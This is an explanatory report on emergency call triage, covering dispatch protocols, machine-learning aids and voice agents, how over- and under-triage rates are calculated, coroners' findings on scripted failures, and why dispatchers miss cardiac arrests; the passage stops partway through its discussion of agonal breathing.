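# Automated triage of emergency calls: error rates, failures and human fallback

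## How does an emergency call become a decision about what help to send?

Emergency call triage is the sorting of calls to an emergency number by urgency, so that a service with a limited number of ambulances can get help first to the people who need it most. The dispatcher answers the call, questions the caller, and either decides on the response or triggers it. Most dispatchers follow a protocol, a set of questions or criteria that leads from the caller's account to a priority, and software usually displays it on their screen. Finland's national agency handled 2,754,870 emergency calls in 2021 and sent ambulances on 828,840 missions (Salminen, Kaartinen and colleagues, 2023, *Differences between the dispatch priority assessments of emergency medical dispatchers*).

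Emergency call centres already handle calls largely by rule, and some are now starting to use machine learning. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, estimated from a poll of 740 emergency communications professionals that 42% of 911 centres (911 is the North American emergency number) were using, piloting or evaluating AI. The respondents wanted AI to start with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls.

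### One call, from pick-up to ambulance

Who answers an emergency call depends on the country. In Denmark, police or fire staff answer the shared emergency number, 112, and pass medical calls on to a nurse or paramedic, according to *The difficult medical emergency call*, a study of Copenhagen calls. Norway has a separate number for medical emergencies, which connects callers directly to a nurse or paramedic. *Frequent contacts to Emergency Medical Services (EMS)* gives the national requirement as answering 90% of calls within ten seconds. The dispatcher needs the address early because an ambulance can set out knowing little more than where to go.

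Next the dispatcher checks for cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping and the chance of survival falls with each minute without chest compressions. In the English ambulance service studied in *Predictors of recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest*, the dispatcher follows an on-screen prompt to ask what happened and whether the patient is conscious and breathing. If the caller says the patient is neither conscious nor breathing, the call gets a cardiac arrest code and the highest level of response. The dispatcher then talks the caller through chest compressions (dispatcher-assisted CPR).

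The husband is awake and talking, so the dispatcher next chooses the chief complaint, the category that best fits the caller's account. Oslo's protocol has 39 chief complaints and Copenhagen's has 38, according to *Why and when citizens call for emergency help*. This choice determines which questions the dispatcher asks next.

The Medical Priority Dispatch System (MPDS), the most widespread protocol, turns a caller's answers into a code. The first number is the complaint, the letter gives the severity from A, the least severe, to E, and the last number marks the subtype. Scott, Clawson and colleagues (2025), who write for the academy that maintains MPDS, illustrate this with chest pain, complaint 10, in *Lumping disparate emergency dispatch priority levels together creates an assumption error*. A patient of 35 or over with chest pain and no other symptom is coded 10-C-3. If the patient is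 clammy, not alert, changing colour or struggling to speak between breaths, or has had a heart attack or angina before, the call gets one of the more urgent 10-D codes. *Nine golden codes*, a study of helicopter dispatch in the East of England, gives an example from the most severe level, 09-E-01, for a patient who is not breathing at all.

Each service decides what response to send for each code. The MPDS only suggests one, such as a single ambulance with an advanced crew and no lights or siren for 10-C-3, or an immediate response with lights and siren for 10-D. Berlin links 2,139 medical codes to a local plan that sets the urgency, the crew's qualifications and the equipment, according to *Quo vadis joint emergency dispatch system?*. *Performance measures of the medical priority dispatch system* (Nicoletta, Robitaille-Fortin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Quebec converts the codes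 into its own priority scale. Crews always use lights and siren for P0 and P1 calls, decide for themselves for P3, and may not use them for P4 and P7. In June 2023 a provincial committee moved 126 codes to a different priority, 102 of them upwards. This changed the response to about 16% of the year's calls in the study, although dispatchers still asked the same questions.

In Oslo, a coordinator allocates the vehicle while the dispatcher handles the caller. *EMCC dispatch priority for trauma patients in Norway* (Nilsbakken, Wisborg and colleagues, 2025) lists the options as an ordinary ambulance, a primary care doctor from the local casualty clinic, a response car with an anaesthesiologist and a paramedic, or a helicopter. The priority also determines the target response time. Norwegian authorities expect help to reach an "acute" patient in a town or suburb within 12 minutes in 90% of cases,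 and an "urgent" one within 30.

Dispatchers do not send every caller an ambulance immediately. In the Swiss canton of Vaud, studied in *Prehospital triage accuracy in a criteria based dispatch centre* (Dami, Golay and colleagues, 2015), they can transfer a caller with a minor problem to a nurse line or send an on-call general practitioner within the hour. The initial priority can also change. Dispatchers in the East of England can change a code by hand as information comes in, and in British control rooms a paramedic, nurse or doctor may review the patients waiting at low priority, according to *'Every day was a learning curve'*.

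### The main protocols and the room they leave for judgement

*The accuracy of medical dispatch*, a systematic review (Bohm and Kurland, 2018), sorts dispatch systems into two types. The MPDS, the system English-speaking countries use most, scripts the questions that dispatchers ask. Jeff Clawson, an American emergency medical technician and dispatcher, developed it in the late 1970s, before medical school, as a set of cards ordered alphabetically by complaint. A company now sells it as software. Dispatchers without clinical training can use it because the script and the local table of responses contain the clinical knowledge.

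Criteria-based dispatch instead leaves the interview to the dispatcher, often a nurse or paramedic, and provides a list of the signs that justify each level of urgency. King County, the area around Seattle, developed its guidelines in 1989 and began using them in 1990, according to King County EMS's *Emergency Medical Dispatch (EMD) Program*. The Nordic countries later adapted the approach. In Oslo, the dispatcher finds the card for the complaint and works down it from the most acute criterion to the least urgent.

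Dispatchers differ even in how they ask about breathing. The protocols in Copenhagen, Stockholm and Oslo all require the dispatcher to verify that a patient is unconscious, but *Description of call handling in emergency medical dispatch centres in Scandinavia* reports that some dispatchers then ask whether the patient is breathing and others whether the patient is breathing normally. The wording matters because a patient in cardiac arrest may still be gasping, which a caller could mistake for breathing. In Vaud, where dispatchers have at least five years of field experience and choose most of their own questions, 60% of the ambulance missions in 2011 carried the keyword "undefined problem". Dami and colleagues suggest that some callers could not give enough information, and that some dispatchers who suspected a serious condition sent the ambulance without spending time on the category.

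England has a third design, NHS Pathways, which the National Health Service runs for its emergency number, 999, and its advice line, 111. Some ambulance services use it and the others use the MPDS. *An analysis of NHS 111 demand for primary care services* describes how the dispatcher asks questions until reaching a symptom of a condition that the answers cannot safely rule out. The software then gives the level of care the patient needs and how soon. The result may be an ambulance or a general practitioner with prescribing powers, so one set of questions covers both a heart attack and a sore throat. The staff are not clinicians, though clinicians can support them or take over the call. *Using computer decision support systems in NHS emergency and urgent care* studied an English ambulance service as it introduced triage software. Staff there had previously taken a name and address and usually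 sent an ambulance, and they received 12 days of training on the new system.

Finland has gone furthest in limiting dispatchers' discretion. Since 2018, its dispatchers have used software called ERICA, which provides mandatory and optional questions and assigns the category and priority automatically. Some categories alone determine whether a call is urgent. If the caller is not with the patient and nobody can reach the patient by phone, the software allows only the two urgent priorities. For psychiatric symptoms, it allows only the two non-urgent ones. In France, by contrast, physicians lead the triage.

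Supporters of scripts argue that they make decisions more consistent and let services hire people without clinical training, while supporters of judgement argue that an experienced nurse can follow up an odd answer that no script foresaw. The evidence does not show which approach is better. Bohm and Kurland found 18 studies, rated nearly all of them as low or very low in quality, and could not pool them because the settings and measures differed too much.

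### Four degrees of automation

A scripted protocol is already a form of automation. In Finland, software assigns each call's priority based on the dispatcher's answers, without using machine learning.

The next degree of automation adds an alert. A model trained on past calls processes the conversation as it happens and estimates the probability of one condition, typically cardiac arrest. If the estimate passes a threshold, a message appears on the dispatcher's screen. The dispatcher can ignore it, so although this technology is newer than a Finnish script, it leaves the dispatcher more of the decision.

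A model can also rank patients who are waiting. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this at two Swedish centres. The trial covered a common situation in which nurses have given two or more patients a low priority and a single ambulance comes free. The dispatcher selected the waiting patients on screen. In the half of cases assigned to the model's help, the interface marked the patient the model rated at highest risk, in red if its confidence was high and orange if it was low. The dispatcher then conferred with the nurses who had taken the calls and sent the ambulance to the patient they judged to need it most.

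The mark was based on a score that combined four predictions: an abnormal first assessment by the crew, transport with lights and siren, treatment by the crew, and hospital admission within 72 hours or death within 30 days. The researchers weighted them 4:2:1:1. Of the model's 2,367 input variables, 861 were answers that nurses had recorded in the centres' rule-based protocol and 1,432 were words or word pairs from their free-text notes. Such a model can weigh the answers better than a person does, but it has little information to use if nobody asked about chest pain.

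The most automated option is a voice agent, an AI system that speaks with the caller itself. New Orleans allows one on its 911 line only when every human call-taker is busy and the caller is within about 200 metres of a crash that someone has already reported, according to TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026). The agent checks whether the caller means the same crash, and if not, the call goes to a person. Other centres keep voice agents off the emergency number. The Salt Lake Valley centre announced one for its non-emergency line from 4 December 2026, according to KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line*.

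### Counting the errors

Checking whether a triage decision was wrong requires a later judgement, called the reference standard, of how urgent the case really was. This standard varies between services and studies. Vaud uses the ambulance crew's score on an eight-level severity scale and counts a patient as urgent from level 4, a condition that could lead to failing vital signs. The Quebec study used how the crew drove to hospital, and the Oslo trauma study used an injury severity score.

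Each choice builds in some error. The Vaud score records the patient's worst state at any point in the mission, so if a patient deteriorates in the ambulance, the dispatcher appears to have made a mistake. Scott and colleagues argue that the Quebec method errs in the other direction. A clammy 58-year-old with chest pain needs a crew quickly because he may be having a heart attack, they say, even if the crew finds him stable and drives to hospital without a siren. They have a product to defend, but their point is sound, because a dispatcher can only judge risk, while the reference standard records the outcome. Sending the crew still ties up an ambulance, even if the patient turns out to be stable.

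An invented service with 1,000 calls shows how the measures work.

| | Urgent by the reference standard | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High priority | 85 | 315 | 400 |
| Low priority | 15 | 585 | 600 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The 15 urgent patients given a low priority were under-triaged, and the 315 non-urgent patients given a high priority were over-triaged. Sensitivity is the share of urgent patients given a high priority, here 85 of 100, or 85%. Specificity is the share of non-urgent patients given a low priority, here 585 of 900, or 65%. Positive predictive value is the share of high-priority calls that were urgent, here 85 of 400, or 21%. A service can therefore catch most emergencies while about four in five of its high-priority responses go to people who did not need one, because emergencies are a small share of calls.

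Papers calculate the "under-triage rate" in two ways, dividing the same 15 under-triaged patients by different totals. Some divide by all urgent patients, which gives 15 of 100, or 15%. Others divide by all low-priority calls, which gives 15 of 600, or 2.5%. Both calculations are correct, although the first rate is six times the second.

The 15% is the chance that a patient with a real emergency gets a low priority. The 2.5% is the chance that a call in the low-priority queue is an emergency. This second rate is useful to a nurse who reviews that queue, but it makes a service look better when most of its callers are not very ill. If the invented service gave every caller a low priority, it would miss all 100 emergencies, and the second rate would still be only 10%. The second rate also depends on the mix of callers. If 300 of the 1,000 calls were emergencies, and sensitivity and specificity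 stayed the same, the service would still miss 15% of emergencies, or 45 calls. Its low-priority queue would hold 500 calls, so the second rate would be 9%.

Real services show the same gap. Each row below starts from one group of under-triaged patients and divides it both ways.

| Study | Share of urgent patients given low priority | Share of low-priority calls that were urgent | Published as "under-triage" |
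|---|---|---|---|
| Dami and colleagues, Vaud | 14% (561 of 3,977) | 4.6% (561 of 12,137) | 4.6% |
| Salminen and colleagues, Tampere region | 15% (126 of 814) | 3% (126 of 4,075) | 3% |
| Nilsbakken and colleagues, Oslo trauma patients | 15% (156 of 1,028) | 47% (156 of 331) | 15% |

Dispatchers in Oslo, Switzerland and Finland miss almost the same share of urgent patients. Oslo's published rate of 47% is three to five times the Swiss and Finnish rates because its patients came from a national trauma registry, where severe injuries were common and low-priority calls were few.

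Hospital trauma research has the same problem to a greater degree. *A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation*, a Swedish study of when hospitals call out their full trauma team, reports 50 severely injured patients who did not get one, which is 4.8% or 53.8% depending on the total used. *Determining the Optimal Cutoff Value for the Reverse Shock Index* notes the criticism that the usual trauma formula understates under-triage when most injuries are minor. Most emergency calls are also for minor cases.

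Over-triage rates also depend on the denominator. In the invented service, 315 of 400 high-priority calls were not urgent (79%), but only 315 of 900 non-urgent patients got a high priority (35%). Vaud published a rate of 78% as a share of high-priority calls. As a share of non-urgent patients, it would have been 52%.

Even a paper that states its formula may report a figure calculated another way. Nicoletta and colleagues define under-triage as the share of urgent patients given low priority, but they report 7.2% for the MPDS alongside a sensitivity of 90%, which implies 10% under that definition. The 7.2% is the share of low-priority calls that were urgent. Subtracting the published sensitivity from 100% is the safest check, because it always gives the share of urgent patients ranked too low.

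## How often do protocols send too little help or too much?

Dispatchers who follow a protocol identify most urgent patients, but they send many urgent responses to people who turn out not to need one. In studies from Switzerland, Finland, Norway and Quebec, they gave a low priority to 6% to 15% of urgent patients, and 62% to 78% of their high-priority responses went to patients who were not urgent. A Swedish study with a stricter test found that dispatchers gave less than the top priority to 45% of the most urgent patients.

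### The main studies

Bohm and Kurland's systematic review includes five studies of how well dispatchers judge urgency across all kinds of call. Sensitivity ranged from 78% to 96% and specificity from 15% to 84%. Nurses in Rovigo, Italy, correctly identified 78% of the patients who needed a physician and 84% of those who did not. Dispatchers in Jämtland, Sweden, correctly identified 96% of urgent patients but only 15% of non-urgent ones.

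Dami and colleagues studied 27,886 missions in Vaud and reported 78% over-triage and 4.6% under-triage, each as a share of the calls at a given priority. Dispatchers missed a smaller share of patients as severity rose. They gave a lower priority to 18% of patients at level 4 of the crews' severity score, the mildest level that counted as urgent, but to only 2% at level 7, which covers fatal illness and injury. That 2% was eight patients, whom dispatchers ranked low on purpose because the caller's account pointed to certain death or palliative care. Some of the over-triage came from a police rule that required lights and siren for calls from public places, for security reasons. Such calls made up 23% of the over-triage before the centre dropped the rule in 2012.

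Salminen and colleagues applied the same two formulas to 6,416 dispatches around Tampere in August 2021 and found 71% overtriage and 3% undertriage. They compared each dispatch with the crew's judgement of urgency, which they inferred from the treatment and transport priority when the crew had not recorded it. Accuracy varied widely by complaint. Only 8% of urgent responses to suspected cardiac arrest went to patients who were not urgent, compared with 80% for chest pain. For general weakness, the most common category, dispatchers gave a low priority to 18 of the 44 urgent patients. The psychiatric category has no urgent priority, so dispatchers ranked all 19 urgent patients in it too low.

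Sweden's dispatchers are not clinicians, but they can ask a nurse to advise them or take over the call. *A registry-based observational study comparing emergency calls assessed by emergency medical dispatchers* (Torlén Wennlund, Kurland and colleagues, 2022) examined 25,025 calls from 2015, of which 23,503 had usable priorities. Ambulance crews triaged each patient on arrival with a colour scale from red to green. The researchers expected the top dispatch priority for red and orange patients, the middle one for yellow and the lowest for green. They counted any mismatch as an error and divided the errors by all calls, a third way of calculating the rates. Over-triage was 26% with or without a nurse. Under-triage was 23% when the dispatcher worked alone and 32% when a nurse helped.

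This does not show that nurses triage worse. Dispatchers asked for a nurse in only 5% of calls, with no rule about when to do so, and may have asked mostly about the confusing ones. The real error rates may also be lower than reported, because the researchers excluded 3,237 calls for which the crew had reported the "same assessment as the dispatcher". It was unclear whether the crew meant the priority or the diagnosis, but many of those decisions were probably correct.

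Nilsbakken and colleagues reported 89% over-triage in Oslo, meaning that 89% of patients with minor injuries got a high priority. They left out moderate injuries. People with minor injuries enter the trauma registry mainly because a hospital called out its trauma team for them, so most had already looked seriously hurt to someone. The 89% is therefore a poor guide to over-triage among the many people with minor injuries for whom no trauma team was called.

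The table puts these studies and the Quebec one on the same two measures, recalculated from the published counts.

| Study | Patients | Reference standard | Published over- and under-triage | Urgent patients ranked too low | High-priority responses to non-urgent patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dami and colleagues, Vaud | 27,886 | Crew's severity score | 78% and 4.6% of calls at that priority | 14% | 78% |
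| Salminen and colleagues, Tampere | 6,416 | Crew's judgement, transport and treatment | 71% and 3% of calls at that priority | 15% | 71% |
| Nicoletta and colleagues, Quebec | 96,099 | How the crew drove to hospital | 76% and 5% of calls at that priority | 6% | 76% |
| Nilsbakken and colleagues, Oslo | 2,644 | Injury score | 89% of minor and 15% of severe injuries | 15% | 62% |
| Torlén Wennlund and colleagues, dispatcher alone | 22,345 | Crew's triage colour | 26% and 23% of all calls | 45% | 42% |
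| Torlén Wennlund and colleagues, with nurse | 1,158 | Crew's triage colour | 26% and 32% of all calls | 70% | 51% |

Even researchers sometimes compare overtriage rates that were calculated differently. Nilsbakken and colleagues write that their 89% aligns with Finland's 71%, but their figure is a share of non-urgent patients. Calculated the same way, the Finnish rate is 30%.

### Why the rates cannot simply be compared

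Recalculating the rates fixes the arithmetic, but the studies still measured different things. The choice of reference standard alone can change a result considerably. *Evaluation of a trauma team activation protocol revision* measured how well a Norwegian hospital chose when to call out its trauma team. Under-triage was 28% and over-triage 74% when judged by injury severity, but 15% and 83% when judged by whether the same patients needed an emergency procedure.

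Dispatch studies show similar gaps. In Quebec, the standard priorities of the Medical Priority Dispatch System (MPDS) had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 33% when judged against how crews drove to hospital. An earlier Toronto study, which Nicoletta and colleagues cite, judged the same system against the Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale and found a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 66%. Some of the difference may come from the patients and the local service, but neither study can show how much.

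Reference standards also contain errors. Torlén Wennlund and colleagues note that the Swedish colour scale, when tested in ambulances, had a sensitivity of just over 80% for high-acuity patients and a specificity of 64%. The crews also knew which priority the dispatcher had chosen, which may have influenced them.

The number of priority levels also matters, because researchers must decide which levels count as urgent. In the Swedish study, dispatchers working alone gave the top priority to 55% of red and orange patients. If the top two priorities both count as an urgent response, and yellow patients also count as urgent, sensitivity on the same calls rises from 55% to 95%, while specificity falls to 10%. Most of the red and orange patients who didn't get the top priority got the middle one, and only 305 of 10,012 (3%) got the lowest.

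Patients can also get better or worse between the call and the crew's arrival. *Daniel Forrest*, a coroner's report from the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, describes a man with a head injury whose family called again when he deteriorated. The dispatcher gave the second call a higher priority because of the new symptoms, and an ambulance arrived 17 minutes later, but the injury was not survivable. A study that compared only the first priority with the crew's findings would record an under-triage, even if the first decision was reasonable at the time.

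The most serious gap is that most of these studies include only people who got an ambulance. The Vaud study left out callers whom dispatchers had passed to the nurse line, and the Quebec study counted only patients taken to hospital, so their under-triage rates miss any emergencies among the others. *Accuracy of emergency medical service telephone triage*, an English study of people with suspected COVID-19, followed 2,000 callers who got no ambulance, of whom 70 (3.5%) died or needed organ support within 30 days. They made up 5% of all patients in the study with those outcomes. COVID-19 can worsen over days, so the figure does not apply to other calls, but it shows that some callers who get no ambulance do have emergencies.

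Over-triage rates in hospital studies also depend on the denominator. *Efficacy of a two-tiered trauma team activation protocol* calculates over-triage as a share of trauma team call-outs. The Norwegian hospital it studied treats about 3,400 people a year with only minor injuries. Few of them would be considered for a trauma team, so including them all would make over-triage look small. Binks, Wallis and Stassen (2026), in *A classification model for the telephonic triage of low acuity abdominal complaints*, cite over-triage rates from 23.4% to 78% worldwide and up to 93.5% in South Africa. Some of that range probably comes from the choice of formula and standard.

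### Does over-triage buy safety?

Dispatch services usually accept over-triage in order to miss fewer emergencies. Bohm and Kurland doubt that this works, citing a Dutch helicopter service that had 44% over-triage and 20% under-triage among 420 trauma patients. Neither figure follows from the other results their review lists for the service, which weakens the example. The listed sensitivity of 87.7% implies that dispatchers missed 12% of severely injured patients, rather than 20%. Even at the lower rate, the service missed about one in eight patients who needed a helicopter while sending helicopters to many who did not.

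The protocol probably sent too little help in some cases and too much in others because it relied on the mechanism of injury, meaning how the accident happened, which is only loosely connected to the patient's condition. A high-speed crash may leave the driver almost unhurt, and a fall at home may cause a fatal bleed. Bohm and Kurland suggest adding vital signs and the location of the injury. They also report that helicopter dispatch in London was more accurate when a paramedic questioned the caller or a ground ambulance crew requested the helicopter than when dispatchers relied on the mechanism alone.

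Within a single system, more over-triage reduces the number of missed patients. When Quebec raised the priority of many codes in 2023, the share of urgent patients ranked too low fell from 6.7% in 2021 to 4.5% that year, while the share of non-urgent patients ranked high rose from 73% to 77%. Quebec's priorities also caught more urgent patients than the standard MPDS priorities would have with the same answers (94.5% against 90%), but their specificity was lower (25% against 33%).

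Nicoletta and colleagues calculated the area under the curve for both sets of priorities. This is the chance that a randomly chosen urgent patient ranks above a randomly chosen non-urgent one, counting ties as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. Both sets scored 0.70, so Quebec's changes moved the line between high and low priority but hardly improved the sorting. Only better information, or better use of it, can reduce both errors, sending too little help and sending too much, at once.

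Over-triaging one complaint also does not prevent under-triage of others. In Quebec, all 11,183 chest pain calls got an urgent priority, and crews found 70% of the patients stable. But dispatchers gave a low priority to 19% of the urgent patients coded as falls and 31% of those coded as "sick person". These two categories accounted for 683 (63%) of the 1,082 urgent patients whom the system ranked too low.

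Over-triage can cause delays, because an ambulance attending a non-urgent patient is unavailable for the next call. Nicoletta and colleagues warn that over-triage raises the risk of having no ambulance free.

### How a script fails

Dami and colleagues wrote in 2015 that nobody had shown whether under-triage at dispatch affects patients' outcomes. The closest evidence is a Danish audit, *Preventable deaths following emergency medical dispatch* (Andersen, Johnsen and colleagues, 2014). It found that 192 of the 94,488 callers whom dispatchers had not given top priority died the same day. Three experienced anaesthetists reviewed the records and recordings of 152 of these deaths, since the other 40 had too little information to judge. The anaesthetists judged none of the deaths definitely preventable and 18 potentially preventable, about one for every 5,249 callers not given top priority.

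That rate is low, but the researchers could trace only 191,524 of the 314,134 calls, because the others lacked a valid identity number or code. Reviewers also differ on which deaths were preventable. A Finnish review that Andersen and colleagues cite rated a third of the deaths in low-priority groups as potentially avoidable.

In 13 of the 18 Danish cases, the dispatcher had not used the protocol or had used it wrongly. One caller found his 77-year-old mother on the floor and told the dispatcher that she might have a broken arm. He also said twice that she had severe difficulty breathing. The dispatcher chose the criterion for a possible fracture and sent an ambulance at the second priority. The crew found her in cardiac arrest, and she died. The reviewers thought the dispatcher should have chosen difficulty breathing, which would have justified the top priority and a doctor. A dispatcher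 who chooses the wrong complaint also asks the wrong questions and can miss other symptoms.

The same thing happens with strokes. According to Bohm and Kurland, a study of 4,712 confirmed strokes in Salt Lake City found that dispatchers had recorded more than one in ten as "sick person" and another one in ten as a fall.

Dispatchers also skip questions or ask too few. *Dispatch guideline adherence and response interval*, a Norwegian study, warns that dispatchers who follow the criteria poorly can miss important information. It cites an Italian study of patients who died after dispatchers coded them as non-urgent. Those calls were shorter than others, and the dispatchers had collected too little vital information. In north-west England, a dispatcher downgraded a call and the service stood down the ambulance. According to NHS England (2026), an audit found that the dispatcher had departed from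 the procedure and should have asked more questions first. The patient had probably been dead for some time before a crew arrived, so it is unclear whether more questions would have made a difference.

Vague symptoms are hard to triage even when the dispatcher asks every question, and older patients have them more often. In the Oslo study, people over 66 made up 53% of the severely injured patients who got a low priority, and half of those patients had had a low-energy fall, such as a fall from standing height. Women had 81% higher odds than men of wrongly getting a low priority, after adjustment for age, injury and other factors. Nilsbakken and colleagues suggest that the criteria fit these patients badly.

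Internal bleeding can be just as hard to recognise. *Prehospital triage of patients diagnosed with perforated peptic ulcer*, a Danish study, found that patients with a perforated or bleeding ulcer were less likely to get top priority than patients with obvious emergencies. Their 30-day death rate, 7.8%, was similar to that of patients with cardiac chest pain or trauma.

Better questions may not solve this. Binks and colleagues built a decision tree from 11,012 South African cases of abdominal complaints, using answers a caller could give, such as whether the patient can walk, has a fever or is bleeding. In its test data, the tree correctly labelled 98% of the milder cases but also labelled 415 of the 522 serious ones as mild.

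Protocols can also fail patients with several conditions at once, because a script usually follows one complaint at a time. Browne Jacobson's *Reports to prevent future deaths issues affecting ambulance trusts nationally*, a law firm's review, describes deaths after which coroners criticised the MPDS. When a head injury keeps bleeding, the algorithm does not account for blood thinners, which make the bleeding more dangerous.

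### What English coroners and safety investigators found

Coroners in England must write a report when an inquest reveals a risk of future deaths. These reports describe in detail how a script fails, and several name the software. They cannot show how often scripts fail, because coroners write them only after a death and so leave out calls that went well.

Theo Tuikubulau, a three-year-old boy in Devon, died of sepsis in July 2022. His mother had told dispatchers that his lips had turned "a little blue" and that he was fighting for every breath. The 999 service used the MPDS, which gave this description category 1, the highest. The 111 advice line used NHS Pathways, which gave it category 2. *Theo Tuikubulau* (Wiltshire, 2026), the coroner's report, includes NHS England's explanation that the MPDS counts a caller's mention of blue lips as a sign of ineffective breathing, whereas NHS Pathways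 has no question about blue lips and does not treat them as a trigger for category 1. Following the Pathways script more carefully would not have corrected this.

*Sandra Millard* (Simpson, 2025) describes a similar gap. Ms Millard, who was 81, called 111 because she could not get out of her chair. When someone is lying on the floor, NHS Pathways prompts local dispatchers to ask whether anyone is with the caller and whom to phone. It did not prompt these questions for someone stuck in a chair, although the coroner thought the dangers of lying still for hours might apply equally. A clinician tried to call her back four times, got an engaged tone and closed the case. Her neighbour found her dead the next day. The ambulance service agreed to change its procedure.

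In other cases the dispatcher's error and the script's limits combine. Miles Robinson, aged 66, had kidney and heart failure and woke with chest pain and vomiting in December 2022. His granddaughter called 999 and said he thought he was having a heart attack. The London Ambulance Service later accepted that it had wrongly put the call in category 3 instead of category 2. With no ambulance coming immediately, he took an Uber to an urgent treatment centre and went into cardiac arrest as he arrived. The coroner also noted that the MPDS could not take account of the patient's own belief that he was having a heart attack (Reeves, 2025, *Miles Robinson*). Correct coding would still not have put him in category 1, because a conscious, breathing patient with chest pain can get no higher than category 2, which has an average response of 18 minutes. Reeves accepted that there were "sound operational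 reasons" for some rigidity.

Scripts also tell callers what to do while they wait. The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB), then England's national safety investigator, examined 15 maternity cases in which triage software had given instructions that could have harmed the mother or baby (*Maternity pre-arrival instructions by 999 call handlers*). HSIB's *NHS 111's response to callers with Covid-19-related symptoms during the pandemic* (2022) suggested reviewing the advice given at the end of calls so that its wording would not deter seriously ill people from calling back.

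A low priority is also more dangerous when ambulances are scarce. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *James Masheter* records repeated calls about Mr Masheter on the evening of 31 March 2024, all triaged as category 3. On the last call, the dispatcher told Mr Masheter's friend that the delay was an hour and a half and that more than an hour had already passed. The friend left, thinking the ambulance was almost there. It arrived at 8:10 the next morning, and the crew found Mr Masheter dead.

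The owners of triage software do not always agree with coroners or ambulance services that it has a fault. *Patients die after multiple warnings about national 999 IT system dismissed*, an article in HSJ, a trade journal for the English health service, counted 11 deaths since 2015 after which coroners had asked for changes to NHS Pathways. It found at least three cases in which a patient died after ambulance services had raised concerns and central agencies had declined to make the change. NHS Digital, which then ran the software, replied that it had assessed the complaints and made changes where they were "clinically necessary". It may have been right to decline some of the changes, because adding a question for every rare danger would lengthen every call.

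### The case for protocols

Supporters of protocols argue that a script makes triage more consistent, gives supervisors a standard for checking each call, and gives new staff something definite to learn. The Danish audit supports the consistency argument, since most of the potentially preventable deaths followed a failure to use the protocol properly. Those dispatchers were nurses and paramedics, which suggests that clinical training does not remove the need for a protocol.

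Protocols also sort patients by severity, even though each level contains many who are not urgent. In Finland, crews judged 55% of patients at the top priority to be urgent, then 25%, 4% and 1% at the levels below. In Quebec, the share fell from 49% at P0 to 5% at P7. *Implementing a nationwide criteria-based emergency medical dispatch system* followed 67,135 Danish calls after the country introduced its national protocol. Patients at the top level were 14.3 times as likely to die the same day as those at the lower levels. The study did not compare the new protocol with the earlier police-run system, so it shows that the protocol sorted patients by risk of death but not whether it was an improvement.

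Scott and colleagues say that studies like Quebec's hide this sorting by treating several levels as one "urgent" group. That explains some of the over-triage, but not all of it. When Nicoletta and colleagues left out P3, the large and mixed middle level, 66% of the remaining high-priority responses still went to stable patients. Scott and colleagues also argue that services could use the codes more finely. For an 82-year-old woman with a possible broken hip after a fall, for example, the MPDS has separate codes for one to two hours on the floor, longer than two hours, and an injury at least six hours old, and a service can assign each its own response. This would help patients like Ms Millard, provided that the script also covers people stuck in a chair.

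Studies disagree on whether medical training improves dispatchers' decisions. Sweden's dispatchers need only a high school education and a 14-week course, and Torlén Wennlund and colleagues found no sign that nurses made better decisions. They also cite a Swedish study in which dispatchers with a medical background were more likely to miss life-threatening causes of chest pain, and a British one in which helicopter dispatch became more accurate when non-clinical staff used an added algorithm. But Bohm and Kurland report that experienced nurses in Rovigo judged the need for advanced care as well as a doctor did. None of these studies assigned calls at random, so differences between the callers could explain the results.

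The strongest argument for scripts may be that correcting a fault in one corrects it for every later call. HSJ's *Man's overdose death prompts changes to 999 software* reports such a change to England's triage software, after criticism that it did not judge the urgency of an overdose by the drug taken. An individual dispatcher's mistake is harder to correct, because a colleague may make the same one the next day. But until someone corrects a faulty script, every dispatcher who follows it will repeat the fault.

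## Why are cardiac arrests missed on the phone?

Dispatchers miss about one cardiac arrest in five, even though the script has only two questions, about consciousness and breathing. The most common reason is that many patients gasp for the first few minutes after their heart stops, and callers mistake this for breathing.

### Why researchers test dispatchers on cardiac arrest

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports that cardiac arrest accounted for 1,110 of 169,049 emergency calls (0.7%) over 16 months in Copenhagen. Dispatchers recognised 77.5% of these arrests and wrongly suspected an arrest in only 0.4% of the other calls. Because arrests are so rare, these false alarms still made up 44% of the calls in which dispatchers suspected an arrest.

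Cardiac arrest also kills quickly. Lapostolle, Agostinucci and colleagues write in *Cardiac Arrest* (2025) that survival is often below 10% in most countries, and they repeat the common estimate that it falls by about 10% for every minute without help. A caller with no training can start chest compressions on a dispatcher's instructions before the ambulance arrives, though compressions by hand give at best 30% of normal blood flow.

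Researchers can also check the dispatcher's decision more easily than in general triage, where studies disagree about who counts as urgent. The crew finds out on arrival whether the patient is in arrest. Denmark records confirmed arrests in a national registry, which Blomberg and colleagues linked to the calls. The check is imperfect because a patient whose heart stops between the call and the crew's arrival may count as a missed arrest.

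### How gasping becomes "yes, breathing"

*Increasing bystander CPR* (Orpet, Riesenberg and colleagues, 2015) examined the questions about consciousness and normal breathing in three months of calls at two centres in King County. Dispatchers recognised 121 of the 135 arrests (90%) in patients they knew to be unconscious. They had classed the other 14 patients as breathing normally. The 90% excludes 37 more patients whom dispatchers had coded as conscious at the start of the call, some of whom may have collapsed later.

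The breathing question is difficult because of agonal breathing, a gasping reflex that can continue for a few minutes after the heart stops. In *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues (2024) reviewed 62 studies for the International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation (ILCOR) and reported agonal breathing in 30% to 60% of arrests. Callers may describe it as gasping, snoring or weak breathing. It is a sign of a recent arrest, so these patients have a better chance of survival than most if compressions start immediately.

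In *'She's sort of breathing'*, Riou, Ball and colleagues (2018) analysed 176 calls about confirmed cardiac arrests in Perth, Australia. They chose similar numbers of recognised and missed arrests, so their percentages do not represent all calls. When dispatchers asked whether the patient was breathing, 113 callers (64%) said yes. Dispatchers recognised the arrest in 28% of those calls, compared with 95% when the caller said no.

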